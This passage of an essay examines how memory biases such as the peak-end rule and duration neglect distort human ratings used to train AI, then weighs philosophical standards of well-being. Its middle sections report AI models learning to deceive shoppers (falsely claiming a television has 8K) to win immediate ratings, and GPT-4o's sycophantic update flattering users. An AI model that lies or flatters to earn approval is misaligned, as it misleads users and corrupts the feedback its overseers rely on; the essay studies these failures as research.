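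The formula is usually simpler for chat assistants. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the best-known systems treat a whole reply as a single step, so there are no separate scores to add up. The learner gives the reply one score and picks up whatever rule the rater used to judge it. Adding up scores becomes a problem when one rating covers many steps, as it does for a video of a robot and would for a long conversation or a task that takes an AI agent all day.

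### The cold-water trials as training data

We can use the formula to work out what a learner of this kind would conclude from the cold-water experiment, but this conclusion is not an experimental finding.

Let S be the total reward for 60 seconds in water at 14 °C, and E the total for the extra 30 seconds in slightly warmer water. The short trial is worth S and the long one S + E. The 60 seconds they share cancel out, so

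P(long ≻ short) = 1 / (1 + e^(−E)).

Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial. The best-fitting value of E is ln(22/10), or about 0.79, which is 0.026 per second. The learner therefore assigns a positive reward to holding a hand in painfully cold water, as it would whenever more than half the students chose the long trial.

An optimiser that controlled the length of the trial would add more of those seconds. If the reward depends only on the temperature of the water, at least one temperature in the extra half-minute must have a positive reward, and the optimiser does best by keeping the water there for as long as it can. At the half-minute's average rate, ten extra minutes would add about 16 to the score, and the learner would predict that fewer than one student in a million would prefer the short trial to the longer one.

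Knox and colleagues assume that the two clips a rater compares are equally long. We can meet this condition by adding 30 seconds with a dry towel to the short trial. E then measures how much better the water is than the towel. It no longer shows whether either is good in itself, but the learner would still keep the student's hand in the water. Kahneman and colleagues doubted that any student would have turned down a towel at that point.

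Suppose a rater judges an episode by its peak and its end, and pain stays at 8 for 60 seconds, then drops to 6 for another 30. As in the earlier example, the milder ending lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 7. If her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with this improvement of 1 in place of the difference in reward, she chooses the longer episode 73% of the time. She would choose it just as often if the milder ending lasted five minutes. The error arises because the learner cannot represent this. It can only credit the improvement to the added seconds, so doubling their number doubles the reward.

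The result does not depend on people using the peak-end rule. A rater who remembered only the average pain would also prefer the longer episode, and the learner would make the same mistake. Duration neglect would distort ratings of pleasant episodes too. If people rate a long pleasant film about the same as a short one, the learner will infer that the extra minutes are worth almost nothing, although people enjoyed them at the time.

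How wrong the learner is depends on which other comparisons it sees. Suppose the same rater also compares 30 seconds of pain at 6 with no pain at all. She remembers the first as 6 and the second as 0, so she almost always chooses no pain. If the learner gets equal numbers of both comparisons, the best-fitting value of E is −0.55. It would now stop the trial after 60 seconds, although it would wrongly predict that she chooses the longer trial only 37% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest when raters compare versions of an unpleasant experience only with each other, and never with avoiding it altogether.

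### Other models of the rater

Knox and colleagues argue that people don't simply add up rewards, even when they know exactly what each step is worth. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

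They propose that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When the outcome of each action is certain, this shortfall is

V(start) − [R(σ) + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the robot could still earn from that point on. They call the shortfall "regret", though it has nothing to do with how anyone feels. A clip of perfect behaviour has a shortfall of zero. The car that is about to crash has a large one, because V is so much lower at the end of the clip than at the start.

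To test this, they taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid of roads, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. Fifty people then compared pairs of clips, giving 1,812 usable answers. The shortfall model predicted these answers better than the sum did. Its average error score was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. This means the shortfall model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the sum and 50% for guessing. The improvement is real, but both models leave most of people's choices unexplained.

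The sum also has a weakness involving duration. If all the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes none of the predictions, so you can't tell from raters' answers whether such an amount has been added. But it can change how the AI behaves. A van that loses $1 per step will hurry to its destination, while one that gains $1 per step will avoid arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that their model avoids this problem if raters judge by shortfall.

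However, the shortfall model would not explain the cold-water choices. After 60 seconds, the best action is to take your hand out of the water, so the long trial has the larger shortfall, and the model predicts that people will choose the short one.

### Peak-end effects in feedback

Few papers on reward learning deal with the peak-end rule directly. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, name it as one of several biases that can make a person's rating of an experience differ from the sum of the values of its moments. They give the learner a memory, so that the reward for a step depends on both the step itself and a hidden state that summarises what the rater has already seen.

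For a peak-end rater, h would need to record the worst pain so far and the current pain. The learner could then make each step's reward equal to the change in the peak-end score. In the example above, the reward would be 1 when the pain drops from 8 to 6 and 0 for each further second at 6. The optimiser would still add a milder ending, but would gain no reward by prolonging it.

Early and colleagues showed that learners with memory can recover rewards of this general kind. In one toy problem, each item moves a hidden dial and is worth its own value multiplied by the dial's reading. When predicting the total, a learner without memory had an average squared error of 5.49, compared with about 0.1 for the better learners with memory. But a computer program generated all the ratings, and none of the problems involved the peak-end rule, so we don't know how well the method would work with people.

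Early and colleagues also ask what an AI should do with a bias once it has learned it. One of their examples is a holiday planner trained on customers' star ratings. If it learned that customers judge a holiday by its peak and its end, it could concentrate the budget on a few key moments to earn more stars. Or it could try to remove the bias and make the whole week good. They leave the choice to others, but note that the learner needs to model the bias either way.

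The bias is hard to remove because an AI can't tell from ratings alone whether a customer misremembers her holiday or remembers it accurately and cares a lot about how holidays end. Two customers who differ in this way could give matching ratings for every possible holiday. This is the ambiguity between errors and preferences that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour.

*Alignment in Time* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a system that works with the peak-end rule by directing an AI agent's limited computing effort towards the worst moments of a long task and towards its ending. The system scored better than the alternatives tested, but the measure of quality gave extra weight to the peak and the end, which gave the system a built-in advantage. The experiment used small language models and no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the results. It also doesn't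 show whether the work as a whole was any better.

Bewley and Lecue instead tried to partly offset the peak-end effect when they collected the ratings. They showed raters two short clips side by side, playing in a loop with no time limit, so that raters could rewatch every part. They did not measure whether this reduced the effect. Raters can also reread a chatbot's reply, but they can't replay a month of using an assistant before rating it.

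In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested a related idea on real feedback from 120 people, who interrupted a robot arm a total of 876 times to correct it. In one model, inspired by the peak-end rule, people's opinion of the robot rose to a peak and then fell until they stepped in. In a simpler model, it fell steadily from the start. The simpler model predicted the moment of interruption better, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.11 seconds. This is only weak evidence against the peak-end rule, because the rule concerns how people look back on an episode, and these people were deciding what to do as they watched.

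The learner may also add its own bias. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) describes how some reinforcement learning systems overvalue experiences with an intense peak because of how they spread credit over earlier steps. The effect depends on the algorithm that updates the network. Accurate ratings would therefore not guarantee an unbiased result, though the effect is not evidence about human raters.

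### Rating before and after the outcome

The raters discussed so far have seen everything that happened and summarised it badly, but people who rate an AI's advice usually don't yet know how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives an AI a reason to make people too optimistic.

A conversation with an AI can be valued in foresight or in hindsight. Let U(s) be how well things will go for the user if the true state of the world is s. The foresight value is the average of U(s) under the user's own beliefs at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the average under a separate model of the world that does not depend on what the AI told her. An AI can raise the foresight value just by changing her beliefs, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to a better decision.

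Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and an AI is advising her on one that doesn't have it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails her requirement at −1, no purchase at 0, and the cheapest suitable purchase at 1. If the AI tells her the truth, she buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the AI says that the television has 8K and is the cheapest that does, and she buys it 95% sure that this is true, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is −1. Training would therefore reward the lie if she rated the AI immediately, but punish it if she waited until she had unpacked the television.

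Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people make bad decisions just to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy, and rated the AI. In some of the training it gave its rating straight after the conversation, and in the rest it first found out what the purchase was like. The simulated outcomes may contain mistakes, but these don't depend on what the AI said, so the AI gains nothing by exaggerating.

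Liang and colleagues trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each shopping task offered three products, and only the AI could see their full specifications. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 to check the results, and did the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. With immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell, in one set of results to below zero. One model learned to say that two televisions had 8K when none in the shop did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and true value rose.

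Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of model on 200 people, 100 for each. Participants received a shopping list with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the AI about the products. They decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

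| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two models almost the same at first, and the gap of 0.05 is far too small to be meaningful in a group of this size. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the model that gave better advice. For the model trained on immediate ratings, people's satisfaction after the conversation had no detectable link to how well they had chosen.

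Participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers had told them what to want. The hindsight model had also been trained on the same kind of task with the same kind of feedback. Real purchases disappoint people in ways that are harder to simulate than a missing feature. Still, the differences in the last three rows are large, and the explanation for them is simple.

The study tests whether a later rating can correct a false belief, not what happens when memory distorts an experience. The shoppers gave their second rating soon after the first, having learned one new fact and had no time to forget anything. The students in the cold-water experiment had felt both trials in full, and nobody had misled them about the water. An AI trained on their later verdict would be learning from the judgement that favoured more pain.

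### When users like the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after a reply. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company did not publish an experiment that separates their effects, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the button ratings.

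Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to release the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial had the same weakness as the training because both relied on what people liked at the time.

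In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". It did not define the term, which could mean anything from a rating given a month later to whether people keep using the product. Continued use is also a flawed measure of satisfaction, because people sometimes return to things they don't value.

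The problem extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

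An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments in detail. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to make amends. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the other experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict, and the effects on feeling in the right and on willingness to make amends were larger.

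Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, but did not check whether they later apologised. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody could check who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The invented conflicts are clearer, because the researchers chose ones in which online readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong. Together, the experiments show that a company that trains on ratings like these will favour the model that makes people less willing to reconcile.

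Hindsight ratings might not fix this. The shopper can see that her television lacks 8K, but a woman whose AI assured her that she was right to shout at her sister may never learn otherwise. Her sister is the person most likely to change her mind, and the woman is now less inclined to talk to her about it. Her rating a month later could be just as high, and it would not reflect the harm to her sister.

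### Whether later ratings are better

Later ratings are also harder to train on. A woman who is glad in June about a decision she made in March may have sent her assistant hundreds of messages in between, and her rating doesn't show which of them helped. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, and argue that training tends to rely on whatever signal is quick and plentiful. The trial of personal advice from GPT-4o showed that a delay doesn't make people good judges of cause and effect either.

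Even if we could solve these problems and collect accurate ratings at any moment, we would still have to decide which moment to use. Faulty memory distorts early ratings less, but these ratings reward an AI for pleasing or misleading people. With later ratings, people have more time to find out the truth, but also more time to forget what the experience was like.

One way to separate the two cases is to ask whether the earlier rater would have agreed with the later one if she had known the same facts. The shopper would have given the AI a low rating immediately if someone had told her that the television lacked 8K, so her later rating is better by her own earlier standard. But a student would probably still have taken the towel after 60 seconds even if someone had told him that keeping his hand in the water would make him remember the trial more fondly, so his later preference does not correct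 an earlier mistake.

Feelings and ratings can also disagree when memory is accurate. Anderson and colleagues mention athletes who push themselves through a painful training session and are proud of it afterwards. During the session, an athlete might say both that it hurts and that she wants to go on, because how she feels is a separate question from whether the effort is worthwhile. An AI that recorded only her discomfort would be wrong to end the session.

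Developers could learn more by asking people for ratings both during and after an experience, and recording what those people learned in between. They could also show people their earlier ratings before asking for the final one. Duration neglect can disappear when people see an episode as a graph, so seeing their earlier ratings might restore some of what memory leaves out. If a person's two ratings still differ when she has all the facts, the developer cannot determine which one to use by collecting more ratings.

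## Which evaluation of a life should count

If a person's ratings still disagree when she has all the facts, a machine can choose between them only by relying on some view of what makes a life go well. Research on memory and choice can expose bad arguments for a view, but it can't show which view is right. Philosophers and economists have proposed adding up what she feels, trusting her judgement when she looks back, following her preferences with the mistakes removed, or finding a compromise between the people she is at different ages. Each proposal sounds reasonable but sometimes recommends things that most people would reject.

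### Adding up the moments

In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) proposed measuring a person's happiness over a period by recording how good or bad she felt at each point and adding up the results. This makes experienced utility the standard. Kahneman argued that judgements made afterwards can lead to "absurd preferences" because they ignore duration.

The best argument for adding up moments is that the total doesn't depend on when someone works it out. A person making plans gives too much weight to whatever comes first, and a person looking back may give too much to the worst moment and the last. According to Kahneman and colleagues, this matters most for actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. Suppose a drug gives ten minutes of pleasure followed by five hours of low mood. The low mood lasts 30 times as long, so the drug is worth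 taking only if the pleasure is more than 30 times as strong. Someone who neglects duration will compare only the strengths, and Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this is why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that order makes no difference. Kahneman and colleagues apply this assumption only to the order of feelings. They agree that the order of events matters, because it changes how people feel. One critic, Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, gives the example of John, who rates a game of football 6 and the beer he has afterwards 7, a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it 5 and the game −3, because running on a full stomach is so uncomfortable, and the total is 2. The total falls because John's feelings change, and feelings of 5 and −3 would add up to 2 in either order.

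A harder case keeps the same feelings but changes their order. The philosopher David Velleman compared a life that begins badly and steadily improves with one that begins well and steadily gets worse. The two lives could contain the same moments, yet most people would rather have the first. Kahneman answered a smaller version of this objection in 2000. In his example, a man wins $500 and then $10,000, and immediately dies. He enjoys the prizes more in that order than he would in reverse. But Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which pleasure came first if all we know is that the man had two pleasures of given strengths just before he died. This is convincing for two pleasures in one afternoon, but less so for a whole life, in which years of effort may succeed or fail.

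Russell raises a more basic doubt in *Human Compatible*. Harriet, the book's imaginary user, can have one of two sequences of feelings:

- 10, 10, 10, 10, 10
- 0, 0, 40, 0, 0

The first sequence adds up to 50 and the second to 40, but Harriet might still prefer the second, and Russell says that no mathematical law can forbid it. He is right, but the theory can accommodate this preference. Under the main theorem of Kahneman and colleagues, an analyst can rescale the numbers before adding them, as long as zero stays at zero and a better feeling never gets a lower score. If we square Harriet's numbers, the sequences are worth 500 and 1,600, so the second ranks higher. The theory does rule out caring only about the best moment, because that would mean being indifferent between the sequences 0, 40 and 10, 40, although the latter has a pleasant moment where the former has a neutral one.

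Rescaling doesn't answer the objection that people want more from life than good feelings. Kahneman accepted this objection early on. In the 1999 *Preface* to a book on well-being, he, Diener and Schwarz wrote that the quality of a life cannot be reduced to its balance of pleasure and pain, and that other values also contribute. The woman who takes the better-paid job to support her parents may end up with a lower total, but it would be odd to tell her she has made her life worse.

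### The self that remembers

Kahneman distinguished the experiencing self from the remembering self. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he asked readers to imagine that at the end of their next holiday they will lose all their photographs and take a drug that erases every memory of the trip. Would they plan the same holiday, and how much would they pay for it? From talking to people, Kahneman had the impression that losing the memories greatly reduced the value of the holiday, and some said they wouldn't bother to go.

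Kahneman then asked about a painful operation without anaesthetic. The patient will scream and beg the surgeon to stop, but a drug will later remove all memory of it. Most of the people he talked to seemed remarkably indifferent to this pain. Kahneman said that he was his remembering self, and that the self who did his living was like a stranger to him.

Someone who judges a life by adding up its moments can also prefer the holiday she will remember, because remembering is itself an experience. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, quote Kahneman as saying that the pleasures and pains of remembering "must surely be counted". But people seem to spend too little time remembering for this to explain their answers. In a 2010 talk, Kahneman estimated that in four years he had spent about 25 minutes remembering a three-week trip to Antarctica,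 the best holiday of his life. He was awake on the trip for about 800 times as long. If he would have refused the same trip without the memories, he must have valued them for something other than the pleasure of recalling them.

Memories may give a life its meaning, because they form the story a person tells about herself and stay with her long after the experience is over. By 2018 Kahneman thought most people cared about that story and wanted to be satisfied with their lives. "I gradually became convinced that people don't want to be happy," he told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, in an interview that Mitrouchev quotes. By happiness he meant the feeling of the present moment, which he had spent years developing ways to measure. Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy* describes satisfaction with life as a long-term feeling that comes from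 achieving goals and building a life you admire.

Kahneman's change of mind supports the remembering self less than it first appears to. Satisfaction with a life is different from a peak-end score, and a person could be satisfied with a life she remembers accurately. His claim was also about what people want, which bears on what is good for them only if getting what they want is good for them. In that case, their preferences are the standard, and memory matters only because they care about it.

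Memory cannot be all that matters either. Suppose a woman with severe dementia spends an afternoon terrified and has forgotten it by evening. If only her memories counted, a nurse or a machine would have no reason to comfort her. Almost everyone would comfort her, for the sake of the person who is frightened now.

Memory still has practical advantages as a measure. Broekharst, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation*, compared four ways of measuring how good or bad a state of health is for the people in it. They rejected physiological measurements because these capture only the moment, and peak-end ratings because many illnesses have no clear end except death. They thought the most promising method was to ask people afterwards what lasting impression an illness had left, although other people's opinions and a wish to make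 sense of what happened can distort the answers.

### Pain that is over

The philosopher Derek Parfit described another patient with amnesia in 1984. In his example, you wake up in hospital, where you have come for an operation that surgeons can perform only without anaesthetic. Afterwards, they give every patient a drug to make them forget it. You ask the nurse whether you have had your operation. She can't remember whether you are the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation tomorrow, and she goes to check.

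Parfit thought that most people would hope to have had the ten-hour operation. Neither of the standards described so far can explain this. A life with the longer operation contains nine more hours of agony, so anyone adding up the experience of each moment should hope for the shorter one. The patient will remember neither operation, so memory gives her no reason to prefer either. She prefers the greater pain because it is over, a preference philosophers call future bias.

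Psychologists have recently tested whether people share Parfit's intuition. In studies that Shardlow and colleagues review, most people preferred ten bad experiences in the past to one in the future. In one study, most people hoped for ten past painful events if they would never remember them, but had no clear preference if their memories were about to return. In another, people became less biased towards the future when they imagined being able to change the past. The bias may therefore come partly from a general habit of not worrying about things we can't affect.

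In their own experiment, Shardlow and colleagues tested whether remembering pain matters more to people than how long it lasts. They asked 325 people to imagine having one of two forms of a brain disease. The treatment for one is an hour of intense pain, which the patient will remember after a night's sleep. The treatment for the other is ten hours of the same pain, which the patient will never remember. Some participants imagined that the treatment was still to come, and others that it was already over. The researchers asked participants either which patient they would rather be or which news they hoped to hear from the nurse. The table gives the share who preferred the ten forgotten hours.

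| | Treatment still to come | Treatment already over |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient would you rather be? | 10% | 27% |
| Which news do you hope to hear? | 14% | 41% |

People who were indifferent to pain they would forget should have chosen the ten hours, unless they minded the gap in their memory more than the memory of the pain. When the treatment was still to come, at least 86% chose the remembered hour, which is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's impression from his conversations. Dread of a ten-hour treatment may have influenced them, and ten to one is an extreme ratio, so the experiment doesn't show that people would ignore memory in a closer case. Once the treatment was over, more people preferred the forgotten hours. The 41% is not clearly different from an even split, and some participants may have been indifferent but had to pick one answer.

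The philosopher Tom Dougherty argued in 2011 that future bias can leave a person worse off if she also dislikes risk, even though nobody can change the past. Suppose a coin toss decides between two courses of treatment. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course involves three hours on Thursday. The patient won't learn the result of the toss, and if she has treatment on Tuesday, a drug will make her forget that treatment.

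On Monday, a doctor offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 30 minutes if she is on the late one. The early course is worse, with five hours of pain in all, so she takes the pill as insurance. By Wednesday, any pain on Tuesday is over and no longer matters to her. The late course is now the worse possibility, so she accepts a second pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the late course and lengthen it by 30 minutes if she is on the early one. Whichever course she is on, she will suffer for a minute longer than if she had refused both pills.

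As with the money pump, a patient who foresaw the second offer could turn down the first. But an assistant that simply carried out her wishes on Monday and on Wednesday would give her both pills.

### Removing the mistakes

The patient's wish for her pain to be in the past might be a mistake that a machine should correct. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give a general method for correcting choices that doesn't assume a person has a utility function. The method starts with all of a person's choices, including those that conflict. It counts one option as better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances.

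This relation can't form a cycle. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the definition would prevent her from choosing any of them when all three were available. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three comparisons must be false. The job candidate from the money pump, for example, chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If she would take A when offered all three contracts, then A is better for her than B, and B is better than C. The method doesn't rank A and C, because she chooses C when offered only those two but A when B is also available.

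The method avoids contradictions by ranking fewer options, and it often gives no ranking where a machine most needs guidance. The woman with the gym membership prefers exercising when she makes the plan and going home when the time comes, so neither is better for her by Bernheim and Rangel's definition.

To go further, an analyst has to discard some choices as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step into the road when the nearest traffic is coming from the right. This choice doesn't show that they want to be run over. The evidence of a misunderstanding has to come from outside the choice, such as from research on attention, because otherwise an analyst could call any choice she disliked a mistake.

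Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to this kind of correction in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that economists who correct preferences treat each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists expect the agent's consistent preferences to appear once they remove the errors caused by the shell, but psychologists have found no such agent.

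They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They then imagine someone with Joe's tastes but with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. This person may still want the cake more when it is in front of him, and that isn't an error of reasoning. Correcting Joe's mistakes might therefore leave his preferences as inconsistent as before.

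This objection is strong where a person's feelings conflict, but weaker where she has a false belief. We can know that the American visitor was wrong about the traffic without finding a rational agent inside her. The students in the cold-water experiment also had a false belief, because on average they thought the longer trial had caused them less discomfort. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always chose the short one. When they judged such descriptions one at a time, most of them made the same mistake as the students. The students' choice therefore seems to have been an error by their own standards.

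Correcting a person's false beliefs would make many of her evaluations consistent, and few people would object to a machine that did only this, at least if it told her what it was doing. Such correction would not help the woman at the gym if she already knows exactly how she will feel and what exercise will do for her. It is also unclear whether future bias involves a false belief, since Parfit's patient knows that the longer operation contains more pain and is still relieved to hear that it is over.

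### Weighing a person's successive selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's conflicting preferences as a disagreement between several people, namely herself at different times. Instead of asking which of them is right, Pettigrew would have her take a weighted average of their utilities. If uᵢ(x) is the utility that her self at time i gives to option x, and wᵢ is that self's weight, she should choose the option with the highest value of

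w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri has to decide whether to train as a police officer or a conservation officer. She knows that either job will change what she values. Suppose her selves rate the two careers as follows. The numbers are invented, and the future self in each column is the one she would become if she took that job.

| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
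| Aneri as a teenager | 8 | 4 |
| Aneri today | 5 | 9 |
| Aneri in ten years | 9 | 6 |
| Average with equal weights | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Average with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

If all her selves get equal weight, she should join the police, although today she would much rather not. If her present self gets most of the weight, she should choose conservation. The case for giving her other selves some weight is that they have a stake in the decision. Her future self has to do the job, and her past self may have made sacrifices for a career she now wants to abandon.

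Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting the weights, which is reasonable advice for Aneri but less useful to a machine advising her. Even if everyone agreed on the weights, her utilities at different times would be hard to compare. A utility function has no natural unit, so we could triple all of Aneri's present utilities and they would still represent the same preferences. With equal weights, conservation would then have the higher average, 12.3 to 10.7. The average is meaningful only if we can tell whether a difference of four matters as much to her today as it will in ten years, and we can't tell that from her choices alone.

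Hospitals already face this problem. *Human Compatible* notes that people's preferences about treatment at the end of life often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. A patient may write at 50 that she never wants to live on a ventilator, then at 70 want to be kept alive on one. If her mind is clear, doctors will normally follow her present wishes. This rule counts only her present self, which is practical because no other self can be asked. It doesn't help with Aneri's decision, which is about what her present self should do about a future one.

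Weighing selves also makes one of Russell's worries more pressing, because a machine could raise the average by making Aneri's future self easier to please. Russell suggests that machines learn people's preferences about how their preferences change. Aneri might be happy for experience and argument to change her mind, but not advertising. He prefers to ask about the process of change because wanting a particular change often amounts to having the new preference already. Someone who wishes she wanted less cake, for example, already prefers a future with less cake in it and needs help acting on that preference.

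### Russell's answer to the two selves

Russell discusses Kahneman's two selves and thinks a machine should not overrule people's preferences by adding up their feelings. If Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret measurements showed that she had enjoyed it more. Russell also points out that Kahneman was ambivalent. Kahneman described the students in the cold water as having made a mistake, but also wrote that "a theory of well-being that ignores what people want cannot be sustained."

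Russell suggests that the remembering self may be judging more than the experience itself. The memory of a wedding day, or of an afternoon spent picking blackberries, can help someone through years of drudgery. When someone decides to repeat an experience, she may be considering how remembering it will affect the rest of her life, and her remembering self is presumably the best judge of what she will remember. On this view, a person's preferences are about whole futures, including the effects of memory. Russell asks us to imagine Harriet experiencing two possible future lives in compressed form, like films, and then saying which she prefers.

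This answer handles the erased holiday well. A future with the memories differs from one without them, and Harriet can prefer the first for any reason. A machine doesn't need to determine whether she values the pleasure of remembering or the story of her life.

It explains the cold-water experiment less well. A memory of 90 seconds in cold water won't help anyone through years of drudgery, and the students chose the longer trial because they misjudged how much it had hurt. Russell could reply that this is an ordinary error, and that the students would have preferred the shorter trial if they had seen both futures clearly. That is probably right, but the machine would then have to correct their choices before treating them as preferences, so the objections to correcting mistakes would apply here too.

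A further difficulty is that Harriet judges the films from memory, after watching them. The students who rated real films largely neglected their length, and people seem to judge whole lives in the same way. In a 2001 study, Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi asked people to rate the life of a fictional woman called Jen, who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly. Doubling the length of her life had almost no effect on how desirable people thought it was. Adding five years that were pleasant, but less so than the earlier ones, lowered their ratings.

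Few people would want a doctor to let them die five pleasant years early because the shorter life made a better story. If Harriet judged her own future as these people judged Jen's, a machine that served her preferences over whole lives would have to accept the earlier death or decide that she had made a mistake. Russell's answer therefore leaves much of the conflict between the two selves unsettled. The machine no longer has to choose between a total of feelings and a memory of them, but it still has to decide how Harriet should consider the two futures and whether she would stand by a preference that gives no weight to 30 happy years.

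Harriet might also judge the two films differently in 2035 than in 2022. Russell mentions serving "some time-averaged" version of her as one possibility and cites Pettigrew's book, but doesn't choose between the options.

### A longer colonoscopy

Doctors can already make patients remember a painful procedure as less unpleasant by extending it with milder discomfort. In the colonoscopy trial, up to three extra minutes of this left patients with a slightly better memory of the procedure and may have made them more willing to come back.

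Armitage gives two arguments for the practice. If more patients return, doctors will catch more disease early, when it is easier and cheaper to treat. The extra minutes also cost a hospital very little, and groups who now have the fewest check-ups might benefit most.

But doctors who don't mention the extension prevent patients from making an informed decision. Armitage accepts that a doctor needn't explain everything, such as why a patient shouldn't eat before surgery. How much to explain depends on how much the patient is likely to care, and most patients would care about extra pain with no immediate medical purpose. The extension also isn't a harmless nudge, because a nudge leaves people free to refuse, and these patients don't know there is anything to refuse. Telling patients about the extension might weaken its effect, as it can with a placebo, but nobody knows because the trial didn't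 test it. The effect might well survive, since the last few minutes would still hurt less than what came before.

Armitage also considers the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm that a doctor foresees but doesn't intend. The doctrine requires that the harm not be the means to the benefit, and Armitage thinks the extension fails this test because the doctor intends the extra pain. This seems doubtful. The memory improves because the last minutes are mild, and it would presumably improve more if they didn't hurt at all, so the discomfort isn't what produces the benefit. But the doctrine also requires that there be no other way to achieve the benefit, and Armitage is right that the extension fails this condition, since there are other ways to persuade people to come back.

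The rival standards lead to different advice about the same three minutes. Patients in the extended group reported average pain of 1.7 out of 10 near the end, so three minutes of it adds about 5 units of pain (rating times minutes), while a whole colonoscopy contains about 99. The return rate was 5 percentage points higher in the extended group. If that difference is real, extending the procedure for 20 patients adds about 100 units and brings one more of them back for another 99, or about 200 in all. Suppose that an undetected cancer would cause 1,000 hours of pain at level 5, or 300,000 units. The extension would then reduce total pain if the extra colonoscopy had more than a 1 in 1,500 chance of preventing that pain. But for a patient who will never need another colonoscopy, the extension adds pain with almost no benefit.

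If we judge by the remembering self, the extension is worth recommending even to that patient, because she will have a better memory. By the same standard, there would be little wrong with extending the procedure by half an hour as long as the pain stayed mild, but few doctors would agree.

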